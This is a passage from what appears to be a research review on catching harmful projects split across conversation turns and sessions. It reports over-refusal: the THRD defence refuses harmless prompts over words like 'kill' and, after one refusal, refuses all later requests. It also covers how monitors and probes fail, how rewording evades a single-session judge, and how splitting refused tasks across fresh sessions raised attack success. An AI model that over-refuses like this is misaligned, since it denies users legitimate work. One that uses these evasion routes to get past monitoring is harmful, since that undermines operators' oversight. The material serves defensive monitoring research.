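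"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" tested 15 models in more than 200,000 conversations, using 600 instructions from six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and summaries. On average, models performed 39% worse when an instruction was split across several messages than when it came in one. Models given all the pieces as a list in one message did 95% as well as with the original instruction, so rewording explains little of the drop.

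Newer models have since replaced all 15. The best of them at the time, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, lost about as much as the small ones.

Most of the loss was in reliability. Laban and colleagues ran every conversation ten times, and a model's best runs were only 16% worse than with a single message. But the gap between its good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. They found four causes:

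- Models answered too early and filled the gaps with assumptions. A model that answers before hearing about the melting will say three hours, when the right answer is five.
- They then relied too much on their earlier wrong answers.
- They gave too much weight to the first and last messages and too little to the ones between.
- They wrote long replies, which contained more assumptions and made it harder to separate what the user had said from what the model had said.

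Reminding the model of earlier information recovered only part of the lost performance. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93% when it received the full instruction at once and 59% when it received the instruction in pieces over several messages. Repeating all the earlier pieces in every message raised the score to 65%, and restating everything once at the end raised it to 77%. In the 2026 conference version, Laban and colleagues add that warning the model to expect an incomplete, multi-message task improved performance by only about 1%.

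These results don't transfer directly to recognizing a hidden plan. The first message always stated the overall goal, which someone with a harmful project would leave out, so the test was too easy in that respect. But it was also harder than a monitor's job, because the models had to build an answer as they went along and their own drafts misled them. GPT-4o scored 91% when it received the list of pieces in one message. A separate model that reads all of a user's requests together, without having answered any of them, may avoid much of the drop in performance.

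### Newer models

Laban's team later repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the drop in accuracy shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, found a similar pattern using 414 tasks adapted from Laban's. Average accuracy for eight models fell from 91.7% with one message to 55.4% with several. The four newest models did well on programming and badly on database queries:

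| Model | Code, one message | Code, several | Database, one message | Database, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96% | 93% | 94% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99% | 99% | 99% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97% | 88% | 94% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98% | 95% | 93% | 36% |

Even on programming, accuracy fell when the user asked two questions that didn't change the task, from 99% to 68% for Gemini and from 88% to 58% for Claude.

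Chen and colleagues focused mainly on ideas that users raise and then reject. In their example, a user is buying four bags, wonders about buying two, and decides against it. The total should not change, but across all tasks such exchanges lowered average accuracy from 55.4% to 47.4%. The rejected idea appeared in 60% of the new errors. A monitor that made the same mistake would count an abandoned idea as evidence against the user.

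A more direct test is to ask the model what the user wants. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) did this with GPT-5.1 after every message in conversations about maths problems. A separate model marked the answers. GPT-5.1 was right 98% of the time after the user had added two details and 96% after two corrections, but only 82% after the user had switched tasks twice. Users also switch tasks when they spread a project over different-looking requests.

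Knowing what the user wants didn't guarantee a good answer either. GPT-5.5 got 80% of database queries right from a single message, but 65% after two switches of task. Correctly restating the user's current request in every message raised that to 75%, recovering about two thirds of the loss. This mostly supports Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the problem is misunderstanding what users intend, not a lack of ability.

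Training can remove much of the performance loss that occurs when a task is divided across several messages. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) taught small models to answer a divided task as they would answer the same task in one message. The models reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance.

### Purposes that users leave unstated

The users in all these conversations eventually say what they want. Models do much worse when they don't.

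*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) describes a user who asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to charge a credit card at the end of the month. The chatbot instead pays immediately from the user's current account, leaving the user overdrawn. In the experiments, a simulated user had between two and six goals and had told the assistant only some of them. The model received the user's plan and mistaken understanding of the situation, and had to name all the goals.

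The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, found between 44% and 75% of the unstated goals, depending on the domain. It found all of them without adding any false ones in only 15% to 56% of problems. Mistral-Small-24B added false goals to 82% of its answers about stacking blocks, usually several at a time. None of the models asked the user a question unless told to, although asking first made them much more accurate in some domains. The models were fairly small, and larger ones would probably do better.

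Larger models have also struggled in tests closer to ordinary conversation. *Beyond expert users* (2026) tested shopping assistants with simulated customers who weren't yet sure what they wanted. No model recovered more than 54% of a customer's preferences. GPT-5.2, since superseded, ended 37% of conversations after two turns and used a fifth of its questions to confirm things customers had already made clear. An earlier benchmark, *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025), found that models can generally uncover unstated preferences by talking to a user, but their success varies widely by task.

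When an assistant looks for harmful plans, inferring a goal the user doesn't have is as worrying as missing a real one, because a wrongly suspected user can't easily correct the mistake.

### Working without a list

When nobody supplies a list of candidate goals, the model has to write one. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) describes a system in which a language model proposes goals after each round of conversation, removes those that no longer seem likely and ranks the rest. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system for a robot that helps someone cook. If the person asks for a quick Italian dinner and boils water, the robot might list several pasta dishes and a risotto, then drop the risotto when the person reaches for the pasta. In cooking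 tests, this system made fewer mistakes than systems that used only words or only actions.

Letting the model propose candidate goals removes the need to foresee every goal, but any goal it doesn't propose gets no probability. Its proposals depend on its own expectations and on the prompt. A model asked for likely reasons to study locks may never mention burglary, though it will put burglary near the top if asked for harmful ones. The candidates can also overlap. "Pasta", "dinner" and "impressing a guest" may all be true, so it isn't obvious what the probability of each one means or how to score the answer. Some tests avoid this by going back to a list. *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026), for example, has models label a user's unspoken motive by choosing from set categories.

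A system without a list can also ask questions, and Ghose and colleagues give a rule for when it should. They measure uncertainty by the entropy of the probabilities,

$$H = -\sum_g p(g)\ln p(g)$$

which is highest when all the goals are equally likely. The robot asks if $H > C \ln n$, where $n$ is the number of goals on its current list and $C$ is the cost of interrupting, which is high just after a question and then falls. With four equally likely dishes, it asks whenever $C$ is below 1. If one dish has a probability of 85% and the others 5% each, it asks only when $C$ is below about 0.42. It then picks the question whose answer should reduce $H$ the most, such as "Do you want red or white sauce?"

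*Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) found that language models don't reliably choose informative questions or update on the answers by themselves, but can learn to. In a puzzle about decoding hidden circuits, a small model trained to imitate a program that follows Bayes' rule solved 97.4% of circuits, compared with 39.8% for the best language model previously tested.

Such training helps only if people with different goals give different answers. If a burglar and a homeowner would both say "I want to protect my house", that answer doesn't help the model tell them apart.

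## Detecting a harmful plan within one conversation

Most systems that monitor conversations for misuse are classifiers trained on conversations labelled harmful or harmless. They output a single number, the estimated probability of harm. They don't need a list of possible goals, but the number doesn't show what the user is planning or which steps remain. These classifiers differ mainly in how much of the conversation they use to compute the score.

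Nearly all the tests use jailbreaks, in which someone tries to get an answer that the model is supposed to refuse. Jailbreaks are easier to detect than decomposition attacks because a successful jailbreak contains at least one harmful reply.

### One turn at a time

The simplest monitor scores each message on its own and uses the highest score as the score for the whole conversation. According to *Conf-Guard* (2026), a study of jailbreak detection, most classifiers work this way and cannot use earlier messages.

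In *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation*, Hassan, Khan and colleagues (2026) compared scoring each turn separately with scoring all the turns joined into one text. Their detector, BAGEL, averages the scores of up to nine small classifiers, each trained on a different collection of prompts. They tested it and some rival detectors both ways on 2,400 conversations, about half of them harmful.

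| Detector | Turn by turn: attacks missed | Turn by turn: harmless flagged | Whole: attacks missed | Whole: harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL, five classifiers | 5.4% | 89.4% | 10.6% | 74.8% |
| BAGEL, nine classifiers | 18.0% | 59.7% | 15.5% | 50.8% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 70.9% | 23.9% | 88.6% | 6.2% |
| ShieldGemma | 77.5% | 19.6% | 83.5% | 10.0% |

Turn-by-turn scoring flagged more harmless conversations in every row, as expected, because each turn is another chance for a false alarm. Joining the turns reduced these false alarms but missed more attacks in three of the four rows. Only BAGEL with nine classifiers improved on both measures. Its result is still a limited test of whole-conversation scoring, because BAGEL had no multi-turn training and the researchers cut longer conversations to fit its 512-token limit.

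If half the conversations are harmful, a detector that flags every conversation has 100% recall, 50% precision and an F1 score of 0.67. BAGEL's best F1 score was only slightly higher, at 0.70, and with five classifiers it scored 0.66. Another detector, ToxicDetector, scored only 0.65 but caught 51% of attacks while flagging 6.7% of harmless conversations, which most operators would surely prefer to flagging everything.

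### The whole history at once

A standard language model compares every token with every other token, so a long transcript takes a lot of computation to process. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) splits the work into two stages. The first turns each message into a summary vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. The second processes the summaries in order, along with who wrote each message, and can also use individual words from the messages. The output is one probability for the conversation. For 24 messages of 256 tokens each, encoding them separately takes about 1.6 million comparisons in each layer of the network, compared with about 38 million if they were joined.

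On 14,038 conversations, this classifier had a precision of 95.9%, a recall of 92.1% and an F1 of 0.94. Claude Opus 4.7, since superseded, had an F1 0.07 lower and twice the false positive rate. Hu and colleagues, who work for the security company Zscaler, combined datasets that define a harmful conversation differently. Some datasets count any jailbreak attempt while others count only successful ones, so the recall figure mixes two kinds of detection.

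Other classifiers do no better with the whole history. In *DeepContext*, Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave four language models used as monitors either the full conversation or only the last five turns. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 score of 0.42 with the full conversation and 0.51 with five turns. GPT-5 nano scored 0.58 and 0.65, Granite Guardian 0.65 and 0.67, and Qwen3Guard 0.51 both times. The researchers think harmless early messages dilute the evidence. But a five-turn window would hold at most five parts of a harmful project, and the projects that Pramod and colleagues used had a median of seven.

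### A running state

DeepContext, the system that Albrethsen and colleagues built, keeps a fixed-size summary of the conversation and updates it after every user message:

1. A small language model converts the new message into a vector $e_t$, giving extra weight to words that are relevant to known kinds of attack.
2. A recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, combines $e_t$ with the previous state $h_{t-1}$.
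3. A classifier takes the new state and the new message together and outputs a probability of harm. It gets the message separately so that one blatant request can't disappear into a long harmless history.

The update in step 2 is

$$h_t = h_{t-1} + z_t \odot (\tilde{h}_t - h_{t-1})$$

where $\tilde{h}_t$ is a proposed new state, $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry, and each entry of $z_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the old state to replace. If an entry of $z_t$ stays at 0.1, about 35% of the old value is left after ten turns. At 0.5, only 0.1% is left. The network sets $z_t$ afresh for each message, using what it learned in training, whereas Baker and colleagues' model of goal inference had a fixed rate of goal change.

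The test set had 210 attacks and 800 harmless conversations. DeepContext caught 83% of the attacks with a precision of 86%, which means it wrongly flagged about 28 of the harmless conversations, or 3.5%. Precision would be much lower in real traffic, where attacks are far rarer. DeepContext had an F1 score of 0.84, while the best of nine rivals had 0.67. Detection took an average of 4.24 turns, and each update took 19 milliseconds. Some of the false alarms were harmless requests to operate software, which DeepContext apparently confused with malicious code.

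The attacks had a median of seven turns and the harmless conversations four, so length alone could have helped DeepContext. *PsychoPass* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. Ozmen and Majumdar represented each of 7,525 attacks as a path through a space in which texts with similar content lie close together, and used the shape of the path to predict whether the attack would succeed. Their classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.991. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case, here a successful attack, scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) But failed attacks always ran to the limit of eight turns, while successful ones ended after an average of 3.3. When they compared only the first six turns of conversations with at least six, the AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70.

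That study shows that DeepContext's results need to be repeated on conversations of equal length. It doesn't measure how well the shape of a conversation separates attacks from ordinary chat, because both groups in it were attacks.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

Running a strong classifier on every message costs a lot, and most messages don't need it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a two-stage system that Anthropic built for Claude. Its input is the conversation, including the reply as Claude writes it. The first stage is a probe, a very small classifier that reads Claude's activations, the numbers that the model computes internally while processing text. If the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier, a fine-tuned version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two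 scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Only a high enough final score blocks the reply, so a false alarm at the first stage only uses some computation, and Anthropic can set the first threshold low. Averaging the scores of the probe and the second classifier helps because the two tend to make different mistakes.

In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it affect users. Out of every 100,000 queries, the probe forwarded about 5,500 for further checking, and the system would have refused about 50. The system used about a fortieth as much computation as a single strong classifier. In about 198,000 attempts to defeat it, paid testers found one serious vulnerability.

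BAGEL flagged 50.8% of harmless conversations, about a thousand times Anthropic's figure of 0.05%, but the two figures measure different things. Hassan and colleagues knew which conversations were harmless. Nobody had labelled Anthropic's traffic, so its figure is the share of all queries refused, including any correct refusals, and it is a rate per query rather than per conversation. If false alarms were independent, a rate of 0.05% per query would affect about 1% of twenty-query conversations.

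The subject matter differs even more. Anthropic's system screens only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and hardly any ordinary conversations involve topics close to these. BAGEL screens for harmful prompts of every kind, and its test conversations came from datasets built for research on jailbreaks and hidden intent. BAGEL also used the thresholds that maximized F1, while Anthropic chose thresholds that keep refusals rare. Recall can't be measured on unlabelled traffic, so the 0.05% figure doesn't show how many harmful queries got through.

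### Reading the model's activations

A linear probe computes a score $z_t = W^\top \psi_t + b$ at each token $t$, where $\psi_t$ is the model's activations, $W$ is a set of learned weights and $b$ is a constant. Cunningham and colleagues average this score over 16 neighbouring tokens so that a single odd word can't trigger an alarm. Even a probe with no memory gets some information about earlier turns, because the model used them to compute the current activations. *NeuroFilter* (2026) also uses the change in activations from one turn to the next, since a probe applied to each turn separately can miss gradual drift.

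Probes tend to react to vocabulary. A biologist and a would-be poisoner use many of the same words, and most probes learn from a few high-scoring tokens. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe trained on the average of the eight highest-scoring stretches of text, so that one alarming phrase isn't enough to trigger it. With the false positive rate held at 1%, it caught about 36% more harmful exchanges than strong earlier probes.

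He and colleagues found that performance still deteriorates in professional conversations full of specialist terms. Their method requires sustained evidence so that alarming words alone don't trigger it, but a long technical discussion can produce a steady pattern of activations that superficially resembles malicious planning.

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, combined a probe with a running state that updates at every token. They divided 6,282 test sessions into separate requests, actions and explanations, each with its own label. The probe caught 93.1% of the harmful parts, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a language model that read the text. It flagged 5.44% of the harmless sessions in that test but only 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from another source. A tenfold difference with the same probe and the same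 threshold shows how much a false positive rate depends on the harmless data. (Kimi K3 flagged just 0.03% of the coding sessions, although it scored each session as a whole.)

They also found that detection got worse as the amount of preceding text grew, both for probes and for language models, although the longer sessions also differed in content. Training a probe on labels for individual parts of a session made it better at locating harm, while training it on one label per session made it better at telling whether a session contained any harm. A plan spread over harmless-looking requests has no single part that deserves the label "harmful", so a probe could learn to find it only from session labels.

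### When more context doesn't help

In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) tested a detector that uses gradients instead of activations. A gradient is the direction in which training would adjust a model's parameters to make a given output more likely. The detector adds "Sure" after the user's text as the model's reply, computes the gradient for that reply, and compares it with a stored average gradient from known unsafe prompts. Its output is the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which is highest when they point in the same direction.

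The researchers scored groups of one or more consecutive user turns and took the highest score in each conversation. With groups of three turns, the detector separated 537 human-written attacks from 183 artificial harmless conversations almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.98. Those harmless conversations were short, polished exchanges about subjects such as cooking and travel. Against 2,000 real conversations with a similar range of lengths to the attacks, the AUROC fell to 0.76. A threshold that flagged 8.7% of the artificial conversations flagged 90.9% of the real ones. (Some of the real ones contained jailbreak text, which the researchers deliberately left in, but nowhere near enough to explain that.)

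Adding context made the results worse on one model and slightly better on another:

| User turns scored together | AUROC, Llama 3.1 8B | AUROC, Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| 7 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| All | 0.74 | 0.59 |

On Llama, single turns did better than the full history even in conversations with at least seven user turns, by 0.86 to 0.74. Sheta and colleagues think that harmless turns dilute the signal, much as Albrethsen and colleagues argued for language models. But on Qwen the full history did best, though hardly better than guessing, so dilution can't be the whole explanation. The method that failed joined the turns together and compared the result with a pattern learned from single prompts, so its failure doesn't show that context is useless for recognizing plans.

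The detector did worst on 149 successful attacks that another program had generated. Its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance, on single turns and 0.31 on groups of three, where the attacks usually looked less suspicious than ordinary conversations. The harmful material was mostly in the assistant's replies, which the detector doesn't process.

### Asking a language model where the conversation is going

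A monitor can also be an ordinary language model with suitable instructions. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, use several such judgments at each turn:

1. One prompt asks how risky the current message is, on a scale $R$ from 1 to 5.
2. Another supplies the conversation in order and asks what the user intends, whether the requests are escalating and whether they form steps towards something harmful. The answer is "safe" or "unsafe".
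3. A third asks whether the assistant's reply might help someone cause harm.
4. A formula combines the current risk with the previous turn's judgments of the history and the reply:

$$F = R + \left(1 - \frac{R - 1}{4}\right)\Omega$$

$\Omega$ is zero if both of those judgments were favourable, and positive otherwise. The history has its full effect when the current message looks harmless ($R = 1$) and none when the message is already alarming ($R = 5$). The system adds a penalty if $F$ has risen over three turns, though as written the rule also applies if $F$ stays level. The system answers normally if the score is low, answers cautiously if it is middling, and refuses if it is above 3.5. After one refusal, it refuses everything else in the conversation.

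Ma and colleagues tried this on two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Attacks that had succeeded between 73% and 100% of the time now succeeded at most 4% of the time. On one difficult set, removing the judgment of the history raised the attack success rate from 1.6% to 26%, which is strong evidence that earlier turns contain useful information. The method adds 15 to 22 seconds of computation per turn.

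False positives are the weak point of this study. The two models refused 12.4% and 18.8% of harmless prompts with the system, up from 9.6% and 16.0% without it. They often refused because of a single word, such as "kill" in a question about stopping a computer process. Those prompts were all single messages, so the test doesn't measure how often the system misreads a long harmless conversation, where one mistake would make the model refuse every later request. Ma and colleagues accept that permanent refusal may be too cautious for a general assistant.

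The defence in *TRACE* is closer to the Bayesian methods. Its model picks out cues from the conversation, scores two competing hypotheses about the user's intent, and then chooses how to respond. Comparing hypotheses makes the model consider an innocent explanation, but a real user might have any of far more than two purposes.

### A goal or a pattern of escalation

A classifier could do well on most of these tests without inferring what users want, just by learning that conversations moving steadily towards forbidden subjects are usually attacks. It would miss a harmful project made of equally mild requests, and it would flag a nursing student whose questions progress from basic pharmacology to overdoses.

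Ma and colleagues' system first refused most of the attacks in the difficult set at the second turn, and nearly all by the third, which is consistent with detecting escalation. They attribute this timing to fairly predictable escalation. When they shuffled the history before the model judged it, attack success rose only from 0.7% to 1.3% on Qwen and from 0.8% to 1.2% on Llama. A system that infers goals should still work well on shuffled history, since people can ask for the parts of a project in any order, but one that relies on escalation should do much worse.

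That small change is weak evidence that the content of the requests matters more than their order. The test used attacks that two simpler defences had already held to between 2.5% and 3.5% without using the history, so the history could add little in any order. Shuffling the difficult set would be much more informative.

Better evidence would come from pairs of conversations with the same length, subject and level of sensitivity, where the requests fit together into a harmful project in only one of the two. An escalation detector would score both about the same, but a system that infers goals should score the harmful one higher. Replacing a request that is essential to the project with an equally alarming but irrelevant one should also lower that system's score.

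The most direct test of whether a monitor recognizes a plan is to have it state the goal and the next missing step, then compare both with the plan that the test's designers wrote. A monitor that flags the right conversations but states the wrong goal has detected something suspicious without recognizing the plan. Most of the systems in this section can't be tested this way because they output only a score.

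## Linking evidence across separate conversations

A monitor that reads one conversation at a time starts again from the prior probability with each new conversation. The burglar's four questions were alarming only together. If the same person asks each one in a separate session, the monitor puts the probability of burglary at about 3.9% each time, which is too low to look worrying. The operator may still have all four transcripts, depending on its retention and access rules, but no program has read them together.

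The assistant has the same problem, because it usually starts each session without the earlier requests. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, gave nine language models two harmful projects that experts had divided into parts, in 1,080 runs total. They counted a run as successful for the attacker if it produced at least half of what the project needed. This happened in 18.7% of runs when all the parts came in one message, 26% when they came one after another in a single conversation, and 37.4% when each part went to a fresh session. The models differed a lot, and at least two were hardly more likely to help when the sessions were separate. The tests did not include assistants that remember earlier sessions, whose memory could be convenient for a monitor to search.

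*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (2025) introduced Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, a method for testing defences that carry information from one request to the next. Its two datasets contain tasks that leading models consistently refuse and that weaker, freely downloadable models can't do. Both conditions are necessary because a user who could get either kind of model to do the whole task would have little reason to seek help with its parts. The researchers found that dividing these tasks was an effective way to get help with them and that stateful defences were a promising countermeasure.

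### Three kinds of memory

A stateful monitor has to keep something between sessions, and researchers have compared three options:

- A full log keeps every message in order, and a language model reads all of it. Nothing is lost, but the log keeps growing and each reading costs more than the last.
- A ranked buffer keeps a fixed number of messages, chosen by a program that scores how suspicious or unusual each one is. It is cheap to read, but the program has to decide what to discard before anyone knows what will matter.
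- A capability inventory keeps only a list of the potentially harmful components that the user has obtained. It is the smallest of the three, and it omits anything that nobody thought to put on the list.

### Reading everything or reading a selection

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compares two methods, a full log and a buffer, with a judge that reads each session alone. Its benchmark, CSTM-Bench, came out in April 2026 and has two sets of 54 artificial scenarios. Each set has 26 scenarios that each contain a different type of attack, 14 with ordinary work, and 14 with harmless work that resembles an attack. Every scenario has a short policy on what the agent may do. For example, a customer service agent must not reveal internal systems. The average attack scenario has about 24 sessions but only about four messages that belong to the attack.

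In the first set, the judge can find something wrong with at least one session of every attack. For the second set, another model reworded the suspicious sessions, and in 12 of the 26 attacks the judge then found nothing wrong with any single session. All three monitors used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced.

| Monitor | Attacks caught, first set | Attacks caught, second set | Ordinary work flagged | Attack-like harmless work flagged |
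|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 of 26 (100%) | 14 of 26 (54%) | 3 of 14 (21%) | 9 of 14 (64%) |
| Full log | 23 of 26 (88%) | 13 of 26 (50%) | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 (50%) |
| 50-item buffer | 25 of 26 (96%) | 19 of 26 (73%) | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 (21%) |

(The harmless scenarios are the same in both sets.)

The single-session judge and the full-log reader both lost almost half of their recall. The judge's loss was expected, since the rewording targeted it. The full-log reader's loss is more informative, because the rewording didn't target it and it had access to every message. Lack of space can't explain this loss, as the longest log took up only 15% of what the model could process. Azarafrooz attributes it to dilution. In six attacks of the second set, the judge still flagged at least one session when reading it alone, but the same model raised no alarm when it read all the sessions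 together. Albrethsen and colleagues suspected the same effect within single conversations.

The buffer performed best, mainly because it kept sessions that already looked suspicious. It caught 13 of the 14 attacks in which at least one session looked suspicious by itself, while the full log caught eight. Of the 12 attacks in which no single session looked suspicious, the buffer caught six and the full log caught five, so linking sessions accounted for little of its lead.

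It isn't clear that the 50-item limit contributed to the improvement. The attack scenarios had between 22 and 40 messages each, so the buffer probably had room for all of them. The buffer program also merged similar messages and sorted them by how unusual they were, and the model got instructions written specifically for reading a buffer. Any of these could explain the improvement. A test with thousands of messages per user, where the buffer has to discard some, would be much more convincing.

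The false alarms are also hard to generalize from, because the attack-like harmless scenarios follow just two patterns, both common in offices: a long series of approvals that ends with one more request for approval, and a job divided between agents working in parallel. The buffer wrongly flagged about a fifth of these scenarios and the full log flagged half, but other kinds of innocent work might give quite different results.

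The second set has only 26 attacks, so the 95% confidence intervals for recall are wide, at 54% to 86% for the buffer and 32% to 68% for the full log. Azarafrooz asks readers to treat all the numbers as directional, and notes that the tests used one model family and unrefined prompts. Nobody reworded the attacks specifically to evade the buffer, so these results don't show how well it would detect attacks that were.

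The full log has a higher headline score on the benchmark than the buffer on both sets, 0.87 to 0.78 and 0.72 to 0.69. But 30% of that score depends on how stable the buffer's order is, because a stable order makes the buffer cheaper to run. The full log has no buffer and gets full marks on this part by default, so the headline score is a poor way to compare these two monitors.

CSTM-Bench also penalizes a monitor that withdraws a correct alarm when the user later says the earlier work was authorized. This is sensible, since the monitor can't verify this. Unfortunately, it also can't verify what an honest user says to clear up a misunderstanding.

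### Counting what a user has obtained

Isak and Dressman's detector, also called Magnet (August 2026), doesn't keep messages at all. It works like this:

1. Experts choose the harms to watch for and list the components that each one requires.
2. After each session $j$, a language model reads the assistant's replies, but not the user's requests, and marks every component as present (1) or absent (0). The result is a row of bits, $v_j$.
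3. The program merges the rows with a logical OR, $V = v_1 \lor v_2 \lor \ldots \lor v_m$, so a component counts as obtained if it appeared in any session.
4. If a harm has $n$ components and the user has obtained $k$ of them, the program flags the user once $k/n$ reaches a chosen threshold.

Suppose that the "harm" is opening a café, which takes five documents, and that a user has had four sessions with the assistant.

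| Session | Menu | Hygiene plan | Supplier list | Lease letter | Staff rota |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: writes a menu | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2: plans a holiday | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3: plans hygiene and finds suppliers | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4: rewrites the menu | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Merged | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The user has three of the five components, or 60%. The second menu doesn't raise the count and the holiday doesn't lower it. Written out, the score for a target $T$ with $n$ components is

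$$\text{score}(T) = \frac{k}{n} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in T} V_i$$

This score uses the same formula as goal completion, the basic landmark score, with components in place of landmarks. It also ignores priors, so a catering student who wrote the same three documents as coursework would score 60% too.

Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with a single-session judge and a 20-item buffer on 336 scenarios. All three used the same language model and expert lists.

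| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| 20-item buffer | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | 95.5% | 75.0% | 84.0% |

(Magnet's precision is calculated from its recall and F1.) These percentages fit an even split in which 168 scenarios were harmful, and Magnet caught 126 of them, the buffer 121 and the single-session judge 75. The buffer caught 46 more than the judge and only five fewer than Magnet, so having some memory mattered far more than which kind.

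The harmless half of the test consisted of real ChatGPT conversations and failed attack attempts, so flagging a failed attack counted as a mistake, although an operator might well want to know about it. A harder and more useful test would include people who, like the catering student, collect the same components for honest reasons.

In a second test, on a random sample of 100 attacks, the buffer's recall fell from 72% to 59%, while Magnet's only fell from 75% to 73%. A random sample of that size would usually land within nine points of 72%, so chance doesn't easily explain the buffer's drop, and the paper gives no reason for it. The rest of the test measured the effect of repeated messages, which compete for the buffer's 20 places. The buffer's recall varied between 59% and 71% at first and fell to 43% with the most repetition, while Magnet's stayed between 62% and 73%. This is better evidence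 for an inventory than the small difference in F1, because repetition can't push a component out of an inventory. Adding harmless sessions hardly affected any of the detectors. That counts against the argument, which Isak and Dressman also make, that a buffer loses rare evidence in a mass of ordinary conversation.

Merging with OR makes a false flag more likely as a user's sessions accumulate, an effect the tests didn't measure. Isak and Dressman write that harmless sessions add no bits, which is true only if the model that marks components never marks one by mistake. Suppose it wrongly marks each of five components in 0.5% of harmless sessions, independently, and that three components trigger a flag. The chance of wrongly flagging a harmless user is 0.7% after 20 sessions and 74% after 200, because later sessions can't remove a wrong mark. An operator could let old entries expire, but would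 then also miss slow projects.

The inventory can't distinguish what users asked for from what the assistant added unasked, because the marking model reads only the replies. It also works only for harms that experts have already broken down into parts. The published tests cover two of these harms, phishing and an incendiary device. In those tests, each attacker used one account and none adapted to the detector.

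### Stated intent or obtained capability

Azarafrooz and Isak and Dressman disagree about what a monitor should track. Azarafrooz argues for the prompts, where users express what they intend, and supports this with information theory. Let $G$ be the user's goal, $P$ the prompts, $E$ what the assistant does in response, and $L$ the log of the effects. If each of these depends only on the one before it, they form a chain, $G \to P \to E \to L$, and a standard theorem called the data processing inequality says that

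$$I(G;P) \ge I(G;E) \ge I(G;L)$$

Here $I(X;Y)$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. Information about the goal can get lost along the chain but can't increase, so the prompts must hold the most.

The theorem is correct, but it concerns what a perfect reader could learn, which may be a poor predictor of how a real one performs. In CSTM-Bench itself, the model did worse with the full log than with the buffer, even though the log contains all the buffer's information.

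When the assistant is an agent, it can also find evidence of the user's goal that isn't in the prompt. Suppose a user asks it to tidy a folder, and the folder is full of photographs of other people's front doors. The user's goal shaped the folder's contents directly, so the record of what the agent found is better evidence of that goal than the request is.

The same theorem supports reading the replies if we want to know what the user has obtained. Let $R$ be the assistant's replies and $C$ the set of components that the user has obtained from them. The chain is now $P \to R \to C$, and $I(R;C) \ge I(P;C)$, so the replies carry at least as much information about $C$ as the prompts do. Prompts are still the natural place to start for finding out what users want, but they don't show what users received, because the assistant may have refused a request or answered it only partly.

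Isak and Dressman argue for focusing on capability because users can claim any purpose, but they can't undo having received a component. The CSTM-Bench results support the point about claimed purposes. The two monitors that lost almost half their recall had both read users' descriptions of their own work and tended to accept them.

Harmless projects need many of the same components as harmful ones, which is also a problem for plan libraries. A small business owner may want a login page and code for sending email, just as a phisher does, and the inventory contains nothing to distinguish the two people. Isak and Dressman want to keep intent as a separate signal so that an operator can adjust the inventory and intent signals separately.

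Their experiment doesn't settle the dispute either. The buffer they tested ranked messages by similarity to descriptions of harmful capabilities, so it also tracked capability, but less systematically. No published comparison keeps the memory the same and changes only whether the monitor reads requests or replies.

Until someone runs that comparison, it seems most sensible to use the inventory first, to find the few accounts that have accumulated most of something dangerous, and then to look at the purpose behind those accounts' requests. A false explanation can't keep an account off the initial list, and evidence about intent can still clear the business owner in the second step.

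### What revealed real campaigns

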